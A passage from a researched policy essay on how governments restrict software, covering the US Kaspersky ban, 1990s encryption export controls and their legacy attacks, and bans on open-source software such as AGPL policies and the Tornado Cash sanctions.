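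Users could legally keep the program, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) warned that they would bear the risk themselves. The journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day, described the ban as an attempt to convince existing customers to stop using the software. A government could hardly inspect every home computer, and punishing people for software that came with their laptop would have been unpopular.

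Warning antivirus users that updates will end gives them a reason to switch, even if they don't care about Russia. Without new signatures, the program misses more and more new malware, though the computer otherwise works as before. Under a removal order, users must give up software that still works and often pay for a substitute, and the government must identify them. To end Kaspersky's updates, Commerce had to direct its order at only one company, whose servers every working copy contacts.

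That reasoning depends on users noticing. Commerce had listed the withholding of updates among the dangers of Kaspersky software, yet its ban required Kaspersky to stop updating the software for all US users. The 101 days between the announcement and the cut-off made this safer than a sudden stoppage. Still, someone who missed the news would have ended up with a program that looked active but protected them less each week against ordinary criminals. For that user, the ban removed a possible threat from Moscow but made the gradual loss of protection certain.

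### The move to UltraAV

Kaspersky dealt with those users by replacing the program. It announced that it would begin closing its American operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable, according to International Trade Insights. In early September it agreed to transfer its American consumer customers to UltraAV, a little-known antivirus product from the US company Pango. SecurityWeek, citing Axios, reported about a million such customers.

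SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports that Kaspersky sent notices from 5 September and began replacing its software with UltraAV on 17 September. Many users said they woke up to find Kaspersky gone and a program they had never heard of running in its place. Some said UltraAV reinstalled itself after they removed it, which made them suspect malware. Pango said only a small number of customers had trouble uninstalling it. Customers could avoid the switch by cancelling their subscriptions beforehand, but the notice on UltraAV's website said no action was required and only hinted that the change would be automatic.

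Pango argued that asking every customer to install new software would have left many unprotected. It was probably right, because people rarely look at their antivirus software, and an opt-in transfer would have missed many of those least able to protect themselves. Users were also right that nobody had asked their consent before putting a program with full access on their machines.

The transfer also confirmed American officials' fear that Kaspersky could use an ordinary update to delete one program from customers' computers and install another without the users agreeing to it. The company did this to comply with the ban, but an attacker who controlled its updates could have done the same.

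### Use after the cut-off

In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott of Bitsight counted the organisations whose networks contacted Kaspersky's update servers before and after the ban. Of the American organisations they had seen doing so earlier in 2024, 58 per cent had stopped by 30 November. More than 1,000 had not, which implies that the original group numbered at least about 2,400. Seven years after the directive, 19 government agencies were still making contact, though the count does not separate federal agencies from state and local ones.

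Bitsight measured organisations, but the ban probably worked best among home users. The automatic move to UltraAV applied only to consumer products, so companies had to choose, test and install a replacement themselves. No comparable count of home users seems to exist, but the share who left Kaspersky was presumably much higher, because most of them had to do nothing.

Contact with an update server doesn't prove that a copy receives updates, either. An abandoned program may keep requesting them after the server has stopped responding, and some of the traffic comes from security researchers. So the count may overstate how many organisations still relied on Kaspersky.

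A leftover copy is still a risk even if nobody relies on it. It keeps its access to the kernel, and any flaws in it go unrepaired. If it still contacts Kaspersky's servers, it also gives the company a channel to the machine. The law forbids Kaspersky to use that channel, but only the machine's owner can close it. The ban therefore works well if the company obeys it. Commerce worried most that the Russian government would order Kaspersky to attack, and the ban offers much less protection against that unless owners remove the software.

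### Warnings, users abroad and licensed engines

Organisations in Germany, whose government had warned against Kaspersky in 2022 but had not banned private use, left faster than American ones. The number of German organisations using Kaspersky fell by 69 per cent between April and November 2024. Worldwide, the number of organisations contacting the update servers fell from nearly 22,000 to about 8,000, or 64 per cent, which was slightly more than the drop in the United States, where the software was banned.

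Umbelino and Olcott ask whether a warning might work better than a ban, but their data aren't enough to tell, because the American ban could have caused much of the decline elsewhere. Germany's warning was two years old when the measured decline began. Multinational companies often prefer one antivirus product for all their offices, so a ban in the United States would push them to replace Kaspersky everywhere. The United States also put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List and sanctioned members of the company's senior leadership, though not Eugene Kaspersky. In October 2024 Google removed Kaspersky's apps from its Android store for users in the United States and abroad.

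Kaspersky could still sell and update its products outside the United States. The ban covers Americans living abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* notes, but not foreign firms that handle Americans' data. An American hospital may have replaced Kaspersky while a billing contractor in another country still runs it on the computers that hold the hospital's records. Kaspersky had more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients worldwide when Commerce acted, and its sales bookings grew 11 per cent in 2023.

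The cutoff also works less well when Kaspersky's engine is licensed for use in another company's product. Commerce banned the integration of Kaspersky software into other products, partly because the code's origin is hidden. Cutting off signature updates weakens those products too, but the owner of a firewall with a Kaspersky engine may not learn that its protection is decaying. The pressure to switch falls on the firewall's maker, who knows what is inside. If the maker has closed or stopped supporting the model, probably nobody will tell the owner.

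The approach spread in 2025 and 2026 but changed little. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove Kaspersky products by 1 April. The American prohibition was still in force in September 2026 with the same exemptions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition*. The Commerce Department has used the same legal power for its connected-vehicle rule.

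With Acronis, a backup-software company, the government returned to the measure it first used against Kaspersky in 2017, an order to remove the software from federal systems. Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026) reported the order in October 2026, and DiMolfetta's *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny over Russian ties* (2026) traced it to concerns that had lasted through several administrations. Acronis can still sell to private customers and update their software. Commerce could try to end those updates too, but users could put off replacing Acronis for much longer than they could Kaspersky, because an old backup program keeps making usable backups until a flaw or a change in the operating system stops it.

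## Controlling code that can be copied: encryption exports

Kaspersky's antivirus program relied on its maker for daily updates, so the US government could push users off it by ending those updates. An encryption program keeps working without its maker, and copying it costs almost nothing. In the 1990s the United States used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. The controls probably slowed the spread for some years, but they also weakened the software that Americans used. The government lifted most of them in January 2000. Many web servers still supported the weakened encryption, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers found ways to exploit it.

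### Why each extra bit doubles the search

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which on a computer is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. If the method has no flaw, an attacker without the key can only try one key after another, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. On average, the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them.

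In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to try 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. A machine of that speed would need these times on average:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 4.5 days |
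| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 59 billion billion years |

Each extra bit doubles the length of the search, so going from 40 to 56 bits makes it 65,536 times longer. Going from 56 to 128 bits doubles it another 72 times. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 59 billion years to find a 128-bit key, more than four times the age of the universe.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. They calculated that a $400 circuit card could find a 40-bit key in five hours, at about eight cents a key over the card's life. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The extra 15 bits allow for computers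 getting faster. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a key loses about one bit of strength in that time, or roughly 14 bits in 20 years.

IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) mentions that the Business Software Alliance, an industry body that opposed the export rules, commissioned it. The report was somewhat too pessimistic about 56-bit keys. It estimated that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find one in three hours, but the foundation's machine, which cost a little less, was about 36 times slower. Its conclusion about 40-bit keys was right, though. Students in France had already broken one in 1995 with idle university computers.

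These figures apply to keys that both sides share. Two computers that have never been in contact usually agree on such a key with public-key encryption. Attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against this method, so it needs much longer keys. A 512-bit public key is weak and easier to break than a 128-bit shared key.

### A munition with a 40-bit exemption

The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, along with weapons. A company needed the department's permission to export a product that could keep information secret, and getting it could take months of negotiation. The department did not have to explain a refusal, some of its reasons were classified, and no court could review its decision. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of 16 experts, describes the system in detail.

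Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could pass a single review and move to the Commerce Department's much looser export list. The programs had to use one of two approved ciphers, and a public key that protected the 40-bit key could have no more than 512 bits. To check a program, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company had to return the correctly encrypted data. The committee found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number probably came from a political compromise.

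Software for banking transactions could also be exported with encryption of any strength, as could software that only checked passwords or detected tampering. American companies could usually get licences to send stronger products to their own foreign subsidiaries, though one company had been waiting more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had called a rubber stamp.

### How an export rule reached American users

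No American law limited the encryption people could use in the United States, but few bought it on its own. It came inside browsers, operating systems and office software, and American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Under the export controls, a company could sell a strong version in the United States and a weak one abroad, or sell the weak one everywhere. Writing two versions was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining both was expensive.

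Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys. The version on its website had 40-bit keys, because foreigners could download it. Downloading was much more convenient than going to a shop, so most Americans used the weak version as well. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

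In an unusual compromise, the export version of Lotus Notes, a program for office email and shared documents, used 64-bit keys from 1996 but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which took about 17 million times longer. In 1997 Swedish newspapers reported that members of parliament and tax officials had been using Notes without knowing about this arrangement.

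The control covered products with no encryption in them if they were designed to let users add it. One large vendor, which sold its main product in modules, told the committee it had found no sensible way to export the product with stronger encryption, so its American customers got a weaker version too. Most of the sites that distributed Kerberos, a free program for verifying users' identities, removed all its cryptographic code to stay clear of the rules. The removal made Kerberos harder to use for checking identities, a use the exemptions were supposed to protect. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed sales of encryption products inside the United States.

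Export controls had their longest-lasting effect through a protocol, a set of rules by which programs exchange data. In 1995 Netscape developed SSL, which protects web connections and later became TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. An American bank's server had to accept browsers abroad that supported only weak encryption as well as domestic ones that supported strong encryption, so the protocol included "export" methods with short keys. The 1999 TLS standard kept them.

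### The case for delay

The government's case for export controls was stronger than its critics usually acknowledged. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and in the mid-1990s much of what it collected was unencrypted. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, but delaying it let them keep reading that traffic for longer. To get an export licence, companies also had to show the government how their products worked.

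The National Research Council committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies offered ordinary office software with encryption built in. However, encryption was not widely used in the United States either, where people were free to use it, so lack of interest may explain much of the low use abroad. The major powers wrote their own encryption. The controls therefore mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Many of the NSA's targets may have been in that group, but the public evidence does not show how many.

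The committee, which included 13 members with security clearances, recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted to make products with DES, the government's own 56-bit standard, easy to export, as long as their makers gave the government full technical details. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. The committee thought the controls had been reasonably effective for hardware but were easier to bypass with software, and that no control could contain knowledge. It also opposed any limit on encryption inside the United States.

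The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another ten years. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke a DES message in 56 hours. Any rule based on a technical threshold probably needs regular updates. The committee had advised raising the limit from time to time, but it misjudged how soon that would be necessary.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program for encrypting email called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. Later versions used 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years for possibly exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the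 copies already abroad.

The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked officials about a cryptography textbook that contained complete programs for strong ciphers. They ruled that anyone could export the book, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this difference to export a new version. They printed its source code, which ran to thousands of pages, and sent the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. This was laborious, but they only had to do it once for each version.

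When Netscape published its browser's source code in March 1998, export rules required it to remove the encryption. Programmers in Australia put strong encryption back in within about a day. American programmers who wanted to join such work had to be more careful. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 2000), a guide for people working on open-source encryption, advised anyone planning to distribute such software to consult a lawyer.

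### Whether foreigners could get it elsewhere

An export control does little good if foreign buyers can get an equivalent product from someone else. Economists and officials call this foreign availability. The law required the Commerce Department to consider it when deciding on a licence, but the State Department could ignore it for anything on the Munitions List. The National Research Council committee noted that a single country with weak controls is enough for a software competitor to emerge.

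In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167, about one in five, used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers, most of them at George Washington University, found the products mainly through web searches. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study.

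A count like this shows that strong encryption existed abroad, but not that it was widely used or well made. In 1996 the committee had looked at brochures from an earlier round of the same survey and found several poor designs, including a British product that accepted one-character keys. The committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues thought foreign and American products were comparable. The count's larger weakness is that a separate encryption program is a poor substitute for a word processor or browser with encryption built in, because most people will not install a separate program.

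The study's company examples are more persuasive than its total. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, and encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that sent a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and replace only the encryption that the United States had weakened.

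Estimates of how much the export controls cost American companies were nearly useless. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low estimate, a few hundred million dollars a year, counted only specialised security products, while the high estimate, many tens of billions, counted every product that might include encryption. Lost sales are hard to count because a foreign customer who never asks an American company for a price leaves no record. Customers who bought elsewhere may also have had other reasons for doing so. Brokat's growth suggests that American companies lost more in sales of the business software sold with encryption than in sales of the encryption itself.

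### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it at public meetings. In 1995 he sued the government, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favour. That September the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government changed the rules before the new hearing.

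Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He first lost his challenge to the export rules, but in April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had since changed.

So neither case produced a final judgment that struck down the controls. The rulings also concerned source code, while most companies sold programs in the form that computers run. Their main effect may have been to make the government weigh the risk of a much broader defeat if it kept fighting. Congress also threatened the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both houses had reported bills on encryption in 1999, though the bills went no further.

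### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that the authorities can demand, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies could export products of any strength that already had key recovery.

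Foreign customers had little reason to want a product that let the American government recover its encryption keys. A federal advisory group, whose 1998 report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, complained that foreign governments and competitors were telling buyers that all American encryption had a back door. At the end of 1998 the administration stopped requiring key recovery plans for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced broader changes, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could export mass-market products with any key length after one review, and people could publish source code on the internet if they notified the government.

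It is hard to tell which pressure mattered most. PGP had been abroad for more than eight years by then, so the spread of code alone does not explain the timing. The growth of online shopping probably explains it better, because by 1999 many ordinary businesses needed the encryption that the rules restricted.

### Weak options still switched on 15 years later

The new rules didn't require anyone to remove the old export methods from web servers. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the reasons experts mostly thought these methods were harmless. A modern browser and server were expected to choose strong encryption even if the server still supported weak methods, and hardly any servers were thought to support them. Breaking a 512-bit public key for each connection also seemed like too much trouble.

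Three attacks showed otherwise. In FREAK, an attacker sitting between a browser and a website used a bug in the browser to make it accept a 512-bit key. In Logjam, the attacker altered the browser's opening message so that the server answered with a 512-bit key exchange, which the browser mistook for an ordinary one. In DROWN, the attacker recorded a modern connection and decrypted it using a server that still accepted a 1995 version of SSL.

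The table shows how many websites were vulnerable to each attack when researchers announced it. The popular sites column covers those among the million most visited that use encryption, and the other covers all servers with certificates that browsers trust.

| Attack | Announced | Popular sites | All trusted servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 10% | more than a third |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
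| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | 22% |

The figures for popular sites under FREAK and DROWN come from *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by Nadia Heninger, who worked on Logjam and DROWN. The wider figures come from Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) for FREAK and from *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) for DROWN. The general form of the DROWN attack needed about 2⁵⁰ steps, roughly a thousand times the number of 40-bit keys.

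*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the Logjam paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports a scan of 14.3 million trusted servers in March 2015. Its introduction gives the vulnerable share as 3.4 per cent, but 4.9 per cent, or about 700,000 servers, fits its count of individual servers better. Most of these used one of two large prime numbers as the starting point for the key exchange. After a week of computing for each number, the researchers could break any connection that relied on it in about a minute.

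The developers of Apache, a popular web server program, added one of those numbers in 2005, five years after the export limit ended. About 564,000 trusted servers were using it a decade later. Programmers put the weak option into new software because the protocol still had a place for it, so it survived on more than just old machines that nobody had updated.

*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) blames the export rules for weakening protocols so badly that people with modern software were harmed. That seems mostly fair, although the engineers who kept the export-grade methods for 15 years deserve some of the blame. The practical damage may have been small, because an attacker had to be able to intercept the traffic and, as Threatpost (2016) noted of Logjam, would probably have needed considerable computing resources.

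The makers of the main browsers responded to Logjam by programming them to reject short keys, which protected users even on sites that had changed nothing. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, so they form a chokepoint, a small number of places through which a component has to pass.

### What the control still does

The United States still controls encryption exports under a system that follows the outline of the January 2000 rules. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes three parts: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

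The review now consists of classifying products. For many ordinary products, the company does this itself and, where the rules require it, sends BIS a yearly list. For more sensitive ones, such as powerful network equipment, it submits technical details and normally waits 30 days before it can export widely. People who publish encryption source code once had to email its web address to BIS and the NSA. Since 2021 they have had to do so only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

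The strictest rules concern the end user. Companies need a licence to sell certain powerful products to government customers outside a list of mostly allied countries. They also need one to sell to embargoed countries or to organisations on the Entity List. In 2014 Wind River, a software company owned by Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for selling products with encryption to foreign government customers and listed organisations without the necessary licences. The company had reported the sales itself.

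The government can enforce these rules because they apply to companies with names, offices and customer records. To classify a product, a company reports facts it already has, and complying costs much less than losing the right to export. An end-user limit works best on equipment that someone has to ship, install and repair, because the seller then knows who the customer is. These rules don't depend on stopping people from copying files, which anyone trying to control published AI model weights would have to do.

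The rules do much less to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments. A ministry that cannot buy an American router can buy a Chinese one or run free encryption software on ordinary computers. BIS can still punish an American company that sells to the ministry illegally, and the reviews let the NSA examine commercial products early, which was one of the original purposes of the control.

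## Prohibiting open-source software

Most of the free encryption programs that a foreign ministry can run without US government permission are open-source software. Their developers publish the source code and let anyone use, change and share it. A ban can cover all open-source software, all software under a particular licence, or a single project and its contributors.

### Licences, copies and forks

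Copyright law normally forbids copying a program without its author's permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance. Permissive licences such as MIT and BSD require little more than keeping the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code to offer its source code under the GPL. People who only run the program have no obligations under the GPL.

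Open-source licences do not restrict who may use the software or for what, as the Department of Defense noted in *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)* (2009), so authors cannot choose their users. Authors can stop publishing new versions, but they generally can't withdraw permission for the old ones.

Anyone may also copy a whole project and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. If the original project closes, a fork can continue under another name, but somebody has to maintain it. The Department of Defense warned in *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022) that its own fork of a project would need separate maintenance, and told its programmes to avoid creating one whenever possible.

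A government that bans open-source software has few people to give orders to. The US Commerce Department could address its Kaspersky ban to one firm, but an open-source project may be a few volunteers in different countries, with no contracts and, as with Log4j, no list of users. Some projects have a company or foundation behind them, but an order to Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, would end that support and leave Linux running.

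### A ban on everything

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, ran a two-week email survey in 2002 of the open-source software the Defense Department used. To interpret the answers, it considered what would happen if the department banned all such software. MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) lists 115 programs and 251 examples of their use. About 52 per cent of the programs were wholly or mainly under the GPL, so a ban on that licence alone would have affected about half of them. The next most common licence, BSD, covered 6 per cent.

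MITRE expected a strictly enforced ban to shut down many or most of the department's web-based services, at least for a time. Programming projects that relied on free tools could have stopped. Some of those tools had commercial substitutes, but Perl, the program that turned up most often in the survey, had none, so programmers would have had to rewrite their Perl code in other languages. MITRE was most surprised by its findings on security, which included 44 examples of security groups using open-source software, including tools for finding weaknesses in networks. A ban would have taken these tools away from defenders but not from attackers.

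The ban would also have been hard to confine. Microsoft Office contained zlib, an open-source library for compressing data, so a rule against open-source components could technically have covered Office too.

MITRE estimated these effects without testing them, and people who liked open-source software were presumably more likely to answer its emailed survey. That bias matters less because the main conclusion depends on how widely people used the software, which the survey clearly undercounted. The survey found nine uses of GCC, a free tool that turns source code into working programs, but MITRE thought the real number was hundreds or thousands of times larger.

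MITRE also found that the department had neither approved nor forbidden most open-source software. Some programmers kept quiet about using it because they feared a superior would tell them it was unapproved. A ban would probably have led more programmers to hide their use, making it harder to find the software, which is the first step in removing it.

A Department of Defense security rule limited software with little or no warranty, on the grounds that no owner could repair it for the government. In 2009 the department explained that the rule did not forbid open-source software, because the government and its contractors could read the code and repair it themselves. By 2022 the department preferred existing government or open-source software to paid products, and warned that refusing to consider any open-source software might conflict with procurement law. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026),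 a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September 2026, keeps the preference for free open-source software over paid products.

### A ban on a licence

Many companies ban particular open-source licences, and they enforce these bans better than governments have enforced most of theirs. The usual target is the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The ordinary GPL requires people to share source code only when they distribute a program. Google runs Search and Gmail on its own servers and sends users only the results, so using GPL code on those servers does not oblige it to publish anything. The AGPL also requires a company that modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network to offer them the source code.

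Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids AGPL code in any product, a ban the company calls "aggressively-broad". Google fears that one engineer could build such code into a main service and oblige the company to publish the service's source code. Staff also need explicit permission to install AGPL programs on a work laptop or phone.

Google does much of its enforcement through its build system, the software that assembles programs from source code. It keeps outside code in a separate part of its shared code store, with a file beside each package that states its licence type. Each product's own file can state how Google will distribute the product. When an engineer builds the product, the system compares the licence type with the distribution method and produces a warning or an error if they conflict. For example, if an engineer adds a GPL package to a phone app, the system reports a conflict because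 it classes the GPL as "restricted" and the app as something Google will send to customers.

Exceptions are recorded in the same files, with the name of the program that may use the package and a comment explaining why. Google's example is a PDF tool whose author sold the company a special licence. AGPL code may not enter the shared store at all.

Companies without such a system often use scanners that compare the licence texts in their code with known licences. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, has an automatic check of this kind, and its programmers have been preparing to turn some of its warnings into errors. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* tells engineers to assume they should not use AGPL code, though the company has approved a few exceptions.

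A company can easily find open-source code it has banned, because authors want people to see their licence and put its text in the package. Nobody gains by relabelling AGPL code the way sellers relabelled Dahua cameras, although an engineer can still paste in a few lines without the notice. The company also owns the machines and employs the people who must follow the ban. It would suffer the harm if the ban failed, so it has a reason to search properly, unlike a contractor filling in a Section 889 form. Removal is sometimes unnecessary, because the author may sell the same code under other terms.

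Other companies probably don't need so broad a ban. The Build's blog post *The AGPL Radioactive by Design* calls Google's ban rational for Google but "a terrible template for everyone else". That seems right for a company that runs an unmodified AGPL database, since the license's network clause applies to modified versions. But if such a company bans AGPL software unnecessarily, it loses only some useful software and can quickly lift the ban.

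### A ban on a program: Tornado Cash

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record on which anyone can see every payment. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides who paid whom. Many people deposit the same amount, such as 1 ether, into a common pool. Each gets a secret code to later withdraw that amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposited, an outsider has about a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor.

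On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which forbids Americans to deal with anyone or anything on it. North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. OFAC listed the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. At least 20 of the contracts had been outside anyone's control since 2020, when the developers gave up their power to change them in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

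GitHub took down the project's repositories and suspended its developers' accounts. Within weeks, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted a copy on GitHub. In September, OFAC explained that Americans could still publish, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub restored the original repositories in read-only form. The contracts on the blockchain kept running throughout.

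Use of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash fell sharply after the United States announced sanctions on it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the announcement, up to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 per cent. The drop does not measure compliance, because many users were foreigners whom the sanctions did not bind, and the blockchain does not show which users were American.

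Brownworth and colleagues suggest two likely reasons Tornado Cash lost users. Its main websites went offline, so people had to reach the contracts in a more technical way, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to the listed addresses. Having fewer users also made it harder for each one to hide their transactions among the others. The pools for small deposits later held more money than before the sanctions, but the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, did not.

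The sanctions had less effect on the people who run Ethereum. Firms called builders choose which payments go into each new block of the record. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash payments generally rose after the announcement. Some large builders began leaving these payments out after a Texas court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them, so a system designed to resist censorship depended heavily on two firms.

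The sanctions then failed in court. Six Tornado Cash users had sued, and in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) three Fifth Circuit judges reversed the Texas ruling against them. OFAC had imposed the sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. The judges held that contracts nobody can own, change or control are not the property of a foreign national or entity. They called OFAC's concerns about money laundering legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

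The ruling may be narrow. The law firm BCLP points out in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many similar projects keep some control over their programs, so the court's reasoning would not seem to protect them. Ordinary open-source projects also differ from the code in that case because they have maintainers and often a copyright owner. But Commerce's power over technology transactions rests on the same act, so a ban on code that no one owns could face the same objection.

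Governments could still pursue the developers, but this could not stop the contracts from running. Dutch authorities arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, days after the sanctions, and the United States charged two others in 2023.

### Contributors in Russia and China

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the leading developers of Linux, removed about a dozen people from the project's list of maintainers, who review changes to parts of the code. Most had Russian email addresses or worked for Russian companies. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. James Bottomley, another senior developer, explained that anyone whose employer was under American sanctions, or was owned by a company that was, could not stay on the list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the change would not be reversed.

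The sanctions worked quickly here because Linux, unlike the Tornado Cash contracts, depends on identifiable people. Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman work for the Linux Foundation, an American organisation that can't risk a sanctions case. The removal ended the Russian maintainers' power to approve changes but left their code in the kernel. Some drivers, the code that operates particular devices, lost the person who knew them best. The removal also couldn't stop Russian companies from using Linux or keeping a fork, and Russia's digital ministry talked of building a separate Linux community.

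American officials also worry about small packages with a maintainer in Russia or China. In August 2025 Hunted Labs, an American security firm, reported that the only maintainer of fast-glob, a JavaScript package for finding files, was a Russian programmer at the technology company Yandex. Developers downloaded it more than 70 million times a week, and Hunted Labs found it in over 30 Defense Department projects. The firm reported no malicious code in the package, and the programmer said nobody had ever asked him to add any. That December Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the national cyber director to deal with foreign influence on open-source software.

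In the spring, the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Secure Software* had already called open-source code from developers worldwide a "significant and ongoing challenge". The Department of War's September 2026 instruction requires its organizations to review such code and weigh the potential for adversaries to own, fund, contribute to or control a project. For any nontrivial open-source component, they must also examine who leads the project and who can approve changes, and distinguish established foundations from unaudited individuals and small groups.

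A package like fast-glob would presumably do badly in such a review, and Linux would do well despite its many Chinese contributors. But the instruction sets no threshold, so two offices could reach opposite decisions about the same package. No federal rule seems to forbid a package because of its maintainer's nationality. Congress exempted open-source software from a 2018 law on suppliers with obligations to foreign governments, as the Department of Defense reminded its staff in 2022.

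A nationality rule would also be easy to evade. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping with XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 added a backdoor into computers that ran the tool. In March, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and found the cause before the code had spread widely. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or where they lived. A rule based on declared identities would have removed the fast-glob programmer, who used his own name, but not Jia Tan.

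### Whether pressure on a few hosts is enough

Each of these prohibitions relied on an organisation with an incentive to enforce it. Google can discipline its engineers, and GitHub, the exchanges and the Linux Foundation all had reason to fear the Treasury. No such organisation controls a copy on someone's own computer, and under an open-source licence its owner needs no further permission. MITRE's hypothetical ban might have been enforceable inside the Defense Department because the department, like Google, can discipline its staff, but the ban would have destroyed many of the department's own systems.

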